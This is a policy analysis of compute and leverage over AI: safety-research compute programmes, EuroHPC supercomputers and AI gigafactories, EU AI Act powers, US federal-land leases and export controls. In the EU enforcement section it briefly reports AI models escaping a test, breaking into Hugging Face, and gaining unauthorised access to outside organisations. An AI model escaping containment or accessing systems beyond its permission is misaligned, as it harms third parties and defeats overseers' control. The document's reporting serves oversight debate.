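### Compute for safety researchers

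A few programmes do reserve compute for safety. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making advanced AI systems behave as people intend. The project began with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and offered grants of up to £1 million. Amazon Web Services promised up to £5 million in cloud credits. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with support from OpenAI and Microsoft, and UK AISI had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries.

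At £2 an hour, Amazon's credits would buy 2.5 million GPU-hours, or about 42,000 for each of the 60 projects if shared equally. Credits suit an international fund better than UK AISI's own hours on Isambard-AI, which it could have used instead. A researcher in Canada or Australia can use Amazon credits, but projects on the AIRR must take place in the UK.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has given safety researchers free time on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100s. Running constantly for a year at peak speed, these could perform about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly 80% of what CSET counted for all the early NAIRR projects, in every field. The center supported only safety research, so researchers did not have to compete with people working on crops or proteins. It did not need to own the hardware to do this, because the cluster was in Oracle's cloud.

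Both programmes also avoid some of NAIRR's delays and competing goals, for reasons unrelated to who owns the chips. Who sets the priorities has probably mattered more to safety researchers than who owns the machines. A public machine has advantages for researchers who need many linked GPUs for a year or more, or who want to keep their plans from AI companies. Credits are better for researchers abroad, for short projects and for anyone who needs a newer chip than the public centres have.

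The National Deep Inference Fabric, the service under construction at Northeastern, addresses a different shortage, the GPU memory needed to load large models. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out how it produces its answers, and they have to load the whole model even for a tiny experiment. A trillion-weight model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and probably 16 in practice. Ten teams working separately would tie up 160 GPUs, many of them idle while people read their results.

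The Fabric's operators load the model once, and each team sends a short program that reads or changes the model's internal numbers. This lets the ten teams share 16 GPUs. NSF funds the service, which uses the DeltaAI supercomputer in Illinois, and intends it for models of up to a trillion weights. The same software could run on rented GPUs, but a public machine suits it well because the model has to stay loaded for long periods and many people can use it at once.

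### What 10,000 GPU-hours can buy

A team with its own award can do a lot of work on a model of moderate size. NAIRR pilot awards have ranged from 5,000 hours on a Texas machine for a protein project (NSF, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*) to 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta for work on vision models at NYU Tandon. A hypothetical award of 10,000 H100-hours to an interpretability team would have cost $23,500 to $32,800 to rent at March to September 2026 prices, far less than a researcher's annual salary.

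The team might train sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal numbers into separate features, such as one that becomes active when the text contains flattery. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's behaviour changes.

Say the team chooses an open-weight model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, each of which passes on 8,192 numbers for every token. It wants one autoencoder per layer, each with 131,072 features, and trains them on a billion tokens. An autoencoder has two sets of weights, one to find the features and one to rebuild the original numbers:

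2 × 8,192 × 131,072 ≈ 2.15 billion weights

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. The calculation is:

- **Running the model once:** 2 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 1.4 × 10^20 operations
- **Training 80 autoencoders:** 80 × 6 × 2.15 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.03 × 10^21 operations

At 400 trillion operations a second, the total comes to about 810 GPU-hours. Research software often runs more slowly, so the work might realistically take three times as long, or about 2,400 GPU-hours. The team could still study every layer and have three-quarters of its award left for mistakes, repeats and experiments with the features it finds.

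The type of chip makes a large difference, because an award in hours says nothing about speed. The public machines in the NAIRR pilot include three generations of Nvidia GPU:

| Chip | Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic (operations a second) | What 10,000 hours are worth in H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 trillion | About 1,300 |
| A100 | 312 trillion | About 3,200 |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 10,000 |

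On V100s, at the slower, more realistic speed, the award would not be enough to train the autoencoders even once, so the team would have to study fewer layers or a smaller model.

It would also have to limit how much data it saves and moves. Saving the output of all 80 layers takes about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 petabytes for a billion tokens. If a cloud company charged 5 cents a gigabyte to move that data out, the bill would be about $66,000, at least twice the price of the GPU-hours. Most teams avoid this by training the autoencoders while the model runs and then deleting the layer outputs.

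The award would be far too small to train a frontier model. CSET's figures imply that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is roughly 1,400 times what the team could do with its 10,000 hours. But safety researchers seldom need to train a model from scratch, and the award would cover more than 20 training runs like the one for O'Brien and colleagues' main model.

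### Access to the weights of closed models

Even a larger award would not let the team do the same work on Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because ordinary access does not expose the models' internal activations. Researchers can use OpenAI's $1 million of NAIRR credits to test whether a model lies or gives dangerous advice, but not to train an autoencoder on its activations.

Researchers can instead study open-weight models, which were four to eight months behind the leading closed models in the British and American tests of 2026. Many findings may carry over to closed models because the designs and training are similar, but some will not. A developer may train its newest model in a way that nobody outside the company knows about, and any resulting safety problem could be missing from every open-weight model.

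The design of the National Deep Inference Fabric suggests a compromise. A developer could keep the weights on its own servers, run programs sent in by approved researchers, and return only the results. It would have to limit those results so that nobody could use them to reconstruct the weights. Researchers would need the developer's consent or a law requiring the developer to grant access, and GPU-hours from NSF or a cloud company provide neither.

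## The European Union: shared supercomputers and legal powers over models

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require developers to give it access to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A separate body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), buys the EU's supercomputers, which are among the world's largest publicly owned machines. Because the legal powers and the supercomputers belong to different bodies, their contributions to AI safety are fairly easy to distinguish.

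### How Europe shares its supercomputers

EuroHPC JU is a partnership between the EU, participating countries and three private associations. Over the EU's 2021–27 budget period, it is supposed to receive about €3.15 billion from the EU, €2.99 billion from the countries and €900 million from the private members, according to the European Court of Auditors' report on the EU's joint undertakings for 2024.

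EUmonitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* covers a 2021 regulation that sets out who owns the EU's shared supercomputers and who can use them. EuroHPC JU owns the most powerful ones, and a national computing centre hosts and runs each of them. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and operating such a machine and gets a matching share of its computing time. The remaining time goes to the host country, or to the group of countries that paid the rest of the cost. For mid-range machines, the EU pays up to 35%. After five years, EuroHPC JU can give a top machine to its host, sell it or scrap it. Five years is close to the useful life of recent American supercomputers.

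JUPITER, in Germany, is the largest of the EU's shared supercomputers. It ranked fifth in the TOP500 in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*. It has the computing power of about 24,000 H100s, more than four times that of Isambard-AI, and at full use could supply about 210 million GPU-hours a year. If the EU has half of those hours, it can allocate about 105 million. The 2021 regulation let companies use up to a fifth of the EU's time for commercial purposes, which would be about 21 million GPU-hours.

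EuroHPC JU counts 12 supercomputers, although one of them, Alice Recoque in France, is not due until 2027.

### AI Factories

In 2024 the EU's member states amended the regulation to make AI one of EuroHPC JU's main tasks. An AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help people use it, especially start-ups and other small companies. There are now 19 AI Factories and 13 "antennas" that offer support, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

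In December 2024 EuroHPC JU chose the first seven hosts and awarded their projects about €765 million. The European Court of Auditors found that it funded this partly by cancelling or postponing several other computing investments it had planned. EuroHPC JU was also short of staff, with 14 of the 39 extra posts it should have filled by the end of 2023 still empty a year later.

The auditors also noted that EuroHPC JU estimated it could lose up to €88.4 million because of advances to a single supplier in financial difficulty. They added that private members had contributed only €2.8 million of their €900 million target. This shortfall is weak evidence about whether companies want to use the machines, because EuroHPC's rules exclude private members from investing in supercomputers and AI Factories, which left them almost nothing to contribute to.

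The audit covered accounts and budgets and has no findings on how busy the machines were. Some companies have put them to serious use. The Finnish start-up Silo AI worked with the University of Turku to train Poro, an open-weight model with 34 billion parameters, on LUMI, EuroHPC's machine in northern Finland. AMD, which made LUMI's GPUs, bought Silo AI in 2024. But one successful project doesn't show whether LUMI was fully used, and even if it was, most of its computing time might have gone to physicists.

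EuroHPC's mission has clearly changed, but this is only partly mission drift. The member states changed the regulation openly, and companies could use the machines before 2024. The budget is stronger evidence of drift, since AI Factories took money that EuroHPC JU had set aside for other supercomputing projects. Start-ups may also be displacing climate scientists or physicists on existing machines, but checking this would require comparing the hours each group used before and after the change.

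Safety testing has never had much of a place in the programme that the 2024 amendment created. The amendment's stated aim is European leadership in "trustworthy" AI, but the programme mainly helps companies build and use AI.

### The gigafactories

The EU's next machines will be much larger, but the public will rent time on them. In January 2026 another amendment allowed EuroHPC JU to support AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI models. In a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026), ten countries, including France, Germany and Poland, supported the plan but wanted several concerns settled before the call for bids.

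EuroHPC JU's earlier guidance let bidders choose between support for capital costs, such as equipment, and a promise to buy computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) offers only the promise to buy time. Groups of companies and other investors will build and run the sites, while the EU and national governments buy a guaranteed share of the computing time.

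| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Extra EU money for expansion, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which cannot exceed 17% of what a site spends on computing equipment. A medium site therefore has to spend at least €588 million on equipment to receive the full €100 million.

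Only the money for the first phase is firm. The EU is contributing €1 billion, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), and national governments are contributing about the same amount. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget. If all seven sites reached their minimum size, they would have the computing power of 600,000 H100s, about a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

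The public would get only a small part of that. Suppose governments spend €2 billion over the first five years and pay €2 for each H100-hour:

€2 billion ÷ €2 = 1 billion GPU-hours

At their opening size, the seven sites could supply about 9.6 billion GPU-hours over that time, so governments would get roughly a tenth of the total. Their share could be smaller, because the price covers software and support as well as chips, or larger if governments get the volume discounts they are asking for.

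Renting on these terms leaves the consortium with the risk of construction delays and poor resale values. The buyers still have to pay for five years, so they will face much the same problem with ageing chips as an owner would. When a site expands, the price per unit of computing cannot exceed the original, but the market price may have fallen a long way by then.

The gigafactories are not yet under construction. Eighteen countries had signed the joint purchasing agreement when the call opened on 30 July 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but those for the large sites closed on 3 December, and EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 because some countries had not finished approving their budgets. EuroHPC JU had hoped to choose the winners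 in early 2027. Bertuzzi's *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported a target of mid-2028 for opening the sites, which the medium ones may well miss.

### Public control over the gigafactories

The EU will have some control over machines it does not own. A Public Governance Body will have to approve major changes to each gigafactory's ownership, finances or purpose. It will also monitor who uses the site. Operators must screen all their users, including those who rent through a large cloud company, and need the body's approval before they sign an agreement with a foreign organisation that might threaten European security.

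These powers might let the Public Governance Body refuse a foreign developer that wanted to train a dangerous model at a gigafactory. But the rules are mainly about security and European independence, and they do not require users to let anyone test their models. A developer with chips elsewhere could also avoid the rules.

The contract gives governments weaker rights in an emergency than Britain has over Isambard-AI, where it can pause other projects. If governments need an unusually large block of chips, the operator must try to provide it "on a best-efforts basis", and both sides must agree on the arrangements.

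The tender's goals and minimum requirements reserve no computing time for testing whether models are dangerous. Even one-thousandth of the opening capacity of a single medium site would provide about 219,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for almost ten tests like CAISI's at the higher estimate of 22,000 GPU-hours each. The sites will offer tools for checking compliance with the AI Act, but these are mainly for public bodies and small companies using AI, not for evaluators of frontier models.

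### What the AI Act allows

The AI Act regulates developers that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those developers are based. Such models can do many kinds of task and go into many products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

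The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It has four main powers:

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 91 | Demand documents and other information from the developer |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Require the developer to follow the rules or reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
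| Fines | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Article 92 applies when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. An independent scientific panel can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a formal warning. The Commission can then ask for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send questions to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

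Source code is the instructions people wrote to train or run the model, and does not include its weights. The article doesn't mention weights, so a developer could argue that the Commission has no right to copy them. The Commission could reply that reading the model's internal numbers is another technical means of access. An API is enough to measure how well a model hacks, but training a probe requires access to the model's internals.

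Developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed many rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in products or recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, so the Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This should make it easier to investigate AI agents, whose behaviour depends on both the model and the software around it.

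### The first requests to developers

The Commission gained its powers soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He wanted the AI Office to be more active.

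The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that AI companies should get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

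In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had asked companies about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, states that both companies received requests about the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient.

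The EU's AI Office can fine a company that refuses to share documents, while testers in Britain and the United States rely mostly on voluntary agreements and cannot. The Office can also punish a company that answers a formal request with false or misleading information. But requesting documents is the mildest of its powers, and the Office is not publicly known to have forced a developer to accept an evaluation or pay a fine.

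Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some of the models involved were still in testing. But *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. A court may have to settle how far the exemption goes. If it covers everything before release, the EU would have little power over a model that a developer keeps for its own use, even if the model escaped and attacked a European hospital.

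Better access would not settle every disagreement about safety. Developers still decide which tests are convincing enough and when to stop testing, and the AI Office finds their answers hard to compare. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) therefore proposes a public classification of these decisions, so that companies would have to disclose their choices but could still choose differently. It also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which resembles Amodei's proposal for the United States.

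### Who does the testing

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It buys some of its expertise from outside. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million, divided into six contracts. Five cover particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
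- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which come from the way AI and society affect each other

The sixth pays for software and infrastructure to test AI agents.

The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and how much risk is too much. They then develop tests, some of which only the Commission will be able to see, according to the tender notice (European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped prepare the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, won the work on sociotechnical risks.

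Contractors give a small office access to specialists it might struggle to hire. They may also have conflicts of interest, because few people are experts in testing frontier models and many of them have worked for the developers. The AI Office needs enough skilled staff of its own to notice a weak test or a conclusion that is too favorable to a company.

It is unclear whether EuroHPC's machines play any part in this work, and the AI Office could probably do without them. Running ten tests a year like CAISI's on rented chips would cost about $1 million at the higher estimate and much less at the lower one. JUPITER could supply the 22,000 GPU-hours for one such test in about 55 minutes. An agreement to use JUPITER would be convenient, especially in another chip shortage, but the AI Office would need only a very small share of its capacity.

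### If a developer refuses

Suppose an American company sells a closed model in Europe and will not let the AI Office test it properly. Without the weights, the office could not run the model on JUPITER or even on seven finished gigafactories, and the company does not need European GPU-hours.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand the company's documents and, if they are inadequate, formally request access to the model under Article 92. If the company still refuses, the Commission can fine it. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million, nearly as much as the EU has firmly committed to the gigafactories. The Commission may also be able to restrict the model or remove it from the European market under Article 93.

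Most companies would probably give the Commission at least API access before it fined them. Running the tests would cost very little compared with the fine, and a company that refused would also risk losing its European customers. But a company could challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which might take years, and release its next few models in the meantime. It could also stop selling the model in Europe. The AI Office might then never get to test it, although criminals outside Europe could still use it against Europeans. The EU's legal power is therefore strongest over companies that want to do business in Europe, and over models they have already released there.

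The law is much less useful against a Chinese company that publishes an open-weight model and earns almost nothing in Europe. The Commission could fine the company but might have trouble collecting, and a recall would not delete the copies that people have already downloaded. However, the AI Office can test such a model without the developer's cooperation.

Public hardware could become important for closed models if the Commission gained the right to hold their weights, because it would then need a small, very secure cluster. The gigafactories may not be suitable because the tender does not require them to handle classified information.

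## Federal land and the government's hold on private compute

European governments will get some control over the gigafactories by paying for part of their capacity. The United States has tried offering land instead. The federal government owns large sites, many left over from the nuclear weapons programme, with high-capacity power lines, water and room to build. AI companies are short of such sites. A company that builds on federal land owns the data centre and its chips, but the government still owns the land, so the lease could give it leverage over compute it does not own.

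### The conditions in Executive Order 14141

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 six days before he left office in January 2025. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each for frontier AI data centres and to choose developers by the end of June. Companies would pay a market rent and cover every cost, including new clean power to match the electricity they used. They would also have to accept conditions on safety and security:

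- **Testing:** sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to help it evaluate models for national-security and other significant risks
- **Security:** follow federal standards for protecting the site and everything on it, including model weights
- **Investors:** report who was financing the data centre and its models, and limit the role of anyone the departments considered a security risk
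- **Government use:** offer the models to the government for national-security work at market rates or better
- **Smaller companies:** plan to offer start-ups any compute not needed for frontier training

The testing condition covered any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, so a model trained in a private data centre would have come under the agreement once the company used it to serve customers from federal land. But the company would only have had to help with evaluations. The order set no safety standard for models and gave the institute no power to delay a release. The departments could also leave out a condition if they decided it did not serve national security or the public interest.

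President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. Its replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), still offers federal land, along with faster permits and possible loans, grants and tax breaks, but does not mention testing models or protecting weights. The Energy Department opened its first call for bids on 9 September, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, so no company could have won one of the department's sites on Biden's terms.

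### The sites on offer

The Energy Department named 16 possible sites in April 2025 and then invited bids for four of them (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio, was not one of the four but now has by far the largest project.

| Site | Developer | Planned size | Position in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 10 gigawatts | Department working to complete leases |
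| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | Department working to complete leases |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | Chosen for lease negotiations |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Department turned down the bids for now |

The fourth site that invited bids, Idaho National Laboratory, stopped taking them in November 2025. At Savannah River, NNSA says that choosing Amentum for negotiations is not a final lease.

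Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that OpenAI has agreed to rent the Portsmouth campus for 20 years from SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese group SoftBank. Nvidia will be the only chip supplier and will back the financing of the first half. At full size, the campus would draw at least 2,000 times as much power as Isambard-AI. Shillcock (2026) reports in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* that construction should take six years.

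These projects are privately funded. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) reports more than $100 billion of investment at Paducah, all of it private. The government therefore gets large data centres on its land for very little public money, but it does not automatically get a share of their computing time.

### What the department asks of a tenant

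The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) details what the department wanted from a tenant at Oak Ridge.

| Subject | Biden's order | Oak Ridge call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Agreement with the US AI Safety Institute | No requirement |
| Security | Federal standards that explicitly cover weights | A security plan that the department reviews |
| Ownership | Reports on investors, with power to limit their role | Majority American ownership and continuing checks for foreign influence |
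| Compute for others | A plan to serve start-ups | An optional offer to the department's researchers |
| Electricity | New clean power | New generation of any kind |

As landlord, the department retains the right to enter the site, refuse a sublease, and end the lease if the tenant poses a serious security risk that it cannot fix. These powers mainly protect the government against spies and hostile investors. The call also bans uses that endanger the health and safety of the surrounding community. This clause seems meant for hazards such as fires, though a lawyer might argue that it also covers a dangerous AI model.

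Bidders also had little reason to volunteer stronger safeguards. The rent and the bidder's finances counted most in the scoring, while the project plan, which includes security, was in the least important group of criteria.

A government that cared about model safety could use the rule on subleases to get models tested. Companies such as SB Energy build a campus and then rent it to an AI developer. Under the Oak Ridge terms, the department can withhold approval of a subtenant "for any justifiable reason", so it could ask the developer to sign a testing agreement with CAISI before granting approval. If it has the same right at Portsmouth, it could ask OpenAI to sign one too. It would do best to ask before the tenant moves in, because it would have much less to offer afterwards.

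The terms may well differ between sites. Oak Ridge was open only to companies with majority American ownership and control, which might have excluded SB Energy.

The department could also take part of the rent in compute. The Oak Ridge call lets bidders propose this where the law allows it. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 1-gigawatt campus could power roughly 700,000 of them. One-thousandth of that would be 700 chips, about eleven times as many as CAISI needs to test a large model quickly.

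However, a bidder that also wanted a federal loan, which can cover up to 80% of eligible costs, would probably have to pay its rent entirely in cash. The law restricts federal loan guarantees for projects that receive other federal support, and it exempts tenants on federal land only if they pay the full market rent in cash.

### How much a landlord can demand

A company will accept a landlord's conditions if they cost it less than building somewhere else. Suppose a federal site lets it open a 1-gigawatt data centre six months sooner than the best private site. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extra computing time is worth:

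700,000 chips × 4,380 hours × $2 ≈ $6 billion

A test that costs $100,000 is trivial by comparison. The company would worry more that a tester could delay a release or lose the company's weights. Even so, the government could probably have asked for much more than it did at Oak Ridge. But it has almost nothing to trade if a private site would be ready just as soon. xAI built both of its Colossus machines without federal land, so a testing clause in a lease at Portsmouth or Paducah would not have affected them.

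Local opposition to data centres may be making federal land more valuable. As more communities refuse them, the government can demand more from developers who want to lease its land. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the two counties around Oak Ridge have stopped approving data centres for two years, although these bans do not apply in the city itself. According to the Oak Ridge call, local zoning rules do not apply to federal property there.

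Biden's conditions were removed before any company had agreed to them. They would have been harder to remove from a signed lease, which is a contract that can last for decades, though a later administration could have chosen not to enforce them. It is also hard to add conditions to a signed lease, so if the department signs long leases without a testing clause, a future president who wants testing will have to bargain for one or persuade Congress to pass a law. A law would probably be better, since it could also cover companies on private land.

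### Rules that reach private data centres

The federal government can impose some rules without owning the chips or the land. The 2023 reporting rule did this, but it was no more durable than the land conditions because it also rested on an executive order, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). The European Union put its rule in legislation, the AI Act, which requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 training operations. These notices cover models but not the clusters that companies are building.

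Cloud companies could provide information about the developers who rent from them. Lennart Heim and colleagues suggest in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these companies could secure the systems they host, keep records, check what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. A duty to verify each large customer's identity would resemble the "know your customer" rules for banks.

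A cloud company could do much of this without reading anybody's code or data. A training run of 10^26 operations, at the speed assumed earlier for an H100, takes:

10^26 operations ÷ (400 trillion operations a second × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours

That is 32,000 chips running for 90 days, which any provider would notice on its own bills. A customer could hide the run by splitting it between several providers, but that would be technically awkward, and the providers could catch it by comparing records. The method would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but miss Google and other companies that train models in their own data centres.

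In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was not final when Biden left office, and no such general duty appears to be in force in the United States.

Export controls also give the government some power over who gets AI chips. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced ones to China. A licence can carry conditions, much as a lease can. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, provided that both companies met security and reporting requirements. This gave the American government some control over chips it did not own in data centres abroad.

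Export controls don't stop an American company from training a dangerous model at home. They also haven't stopped Chinese developers from releasing models only a few months behind the frontier. Presidents can also change the rules quickly, as in May 2025, when the Trump administration dropped a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world.

| Route | What it gives | Whom it reaches | Position in late 2026 |
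|---|---|---|---|
| Testing clause in a federal lease | Visibility, and enforcement if the tenant can lose the site | Companies that want the land | Biden's version revoked in July 2025 |
| American reporting rule | Visibility | Companies with large clusters or training runs | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU notification duty | Visibility, backed by the Commission's powers of enforcement | Developers that supply Europe | In force |
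| Duties on cloud companies | Visibility, and enforcement if they must cut off customers | Developers that rent chips | Proposed but apparently not in force in the United States |
| Export controls | Allocation and enforcement, with some visibility through licences | Mainly foreign buyers | In force |

### The Vanderbilt argument for public ownership

Some advocates of public ownership have a broader aim than controlling particular data centres. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator at Vanderbilt University, that the American government should own and operate AI infrastructure and models itself. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

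1. AI is so important to national security that the government must be able to judge it and use it well.
2. A few companies control the leading chips, cloud services and models, and their interests can differ from the public's.
3. A government that only buys from these companies loses expertise and comes to depend on them.
4. By running its own AI, the government would build expertise, become more independent and offer an alternative that puts pressure on private companies.

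The first two premises are fairly easy to accept. Glenn Lockwood attacks the later ones in *A critique of the call for public AI*. By then he had worked at a national laboratory's supercomputing centre and moved to Microsoft, so he knew both kinds of machine, but his employer also sold cloud services to governments.

He objects that a government cannot easily hire the people who build and run the largest AI systems. Companies have the biggest machines and pay far more than the federal government, where most salaries stop at a little under $200,000 a year. Supporters of public ownership can point out that contractors run most of the national laboratories and can pay more than the civil service, and that Oak Ridge has operated some of the world's fastest computers for many years. UK AISI also shows that a government can attract good AI researchers. But it did so before Isambard-AI opened, so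 its success supports hiring experts more than it supports buying machines.

Lockwood also doubts that public ownership would make the government independent of its suppliers. A public supercomputer still needs chips, software and repairs from companies such as Nvidia and AMD, and the Argonne machines will need Oracle as well. Roadrunner and Aurora showed how badly a laboratory can be affected when a supplier changes its plans.

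The best reply is that a government depends less on its supplier when it owns chips than when it rents them. A cloud company can end a service at short notice, but chips the government has already bought keep working if its relationship with the supplier breaks down. That protection lasts perhaps five years, until the chips need replacing. It covers open-weight models and models the government trains itself, but not companies' closed models.

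Scale is the hardest problem for the idea that a public alternative would discipline private companies. Switzerland has probably come closest with Apertus, an open-weight model that two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They trained the larger version, with 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens, using a public machine:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

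This is less than a third of what CSET's figures imply for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. Matching the frontier in 2026 would cost a government many times more, and it would have to keep paying as chips and models aged.

A public model can be useful without being the best. Apertus's developers published its training data and methods, which lets safety researchers study how the data affected the model's behaviour. A public service might also hold down prices for ordinary tasks, where a good open-weight model is enough.

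Price pressure from a cheap public competitor would not necessarily make private models safer. Customers notice cost and quality, while much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. A company might even spend less on safety to protect its profits. Supporters can answer that a government would combine public AI with regulation, and that the people running its models would help it write better rules. That would be a real benefit, but it would come more from the regulation and expertise than from taking customers from private companies.

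### When the regulator is also an owner

A government that makes money from AI may be reluctant to restrict it, and one part of a government may be reluctant to punish another. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental laws more often and were less likely to be penalised for it. Developing AI is very different from running a water utility, but a regulator could find a national laboratory just as awkward to punish.

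An independent regulator seems to limit the advantage a company gets from state ownership. Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied European telephone companies in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006). Where the state owned more of the dominant company, that company could charge rivals more to connect to its network. The effect was weaker in countries with more independent regulators.

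The US government has recently acquired several financial interests in AI. In August 2025 it took a roughly 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The government would then profit from each sale that its own export officials allowed. The money may not have been the reason for the decision, since Nvidia had also argued that selling to China would keep developers there dependent on American technology.

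Federal land creates similar conflicts. Under the Oak Ridge call, the Department of Energy could be both a project's landlord and its lender. If the tenant built a nuclear reactor to power the data centre, the call would also let the department authorise it, as an alternative to a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Separate offices in the department do these jobs, but they all answer to the energy secretary.

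Local governments have a financial interest in the Portsmouth campus too. Pike County (2026) has proposed that SB Energy pay local schools, townships and other public bodies $1.5 billion in place of property taxes on the campus. Most of the money would come as $5.4 million a year for each data centre building in operation, or about $92 million a year with all 17 planned buildings running. If a federal agency shut the campus down for safety reasons, these bodies could lose much of that income, so local politicians would have a strong reason to object.

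Congress has dealt with such a conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until 1974, when Congress voted to split it up after years of complaints that it was too lenient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation, has since fined the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned power company that supplies Oak Ridge. Britain still combines the two roles in AI, with UK AISI and the unit that backs British AI start-ups in the same ministry.

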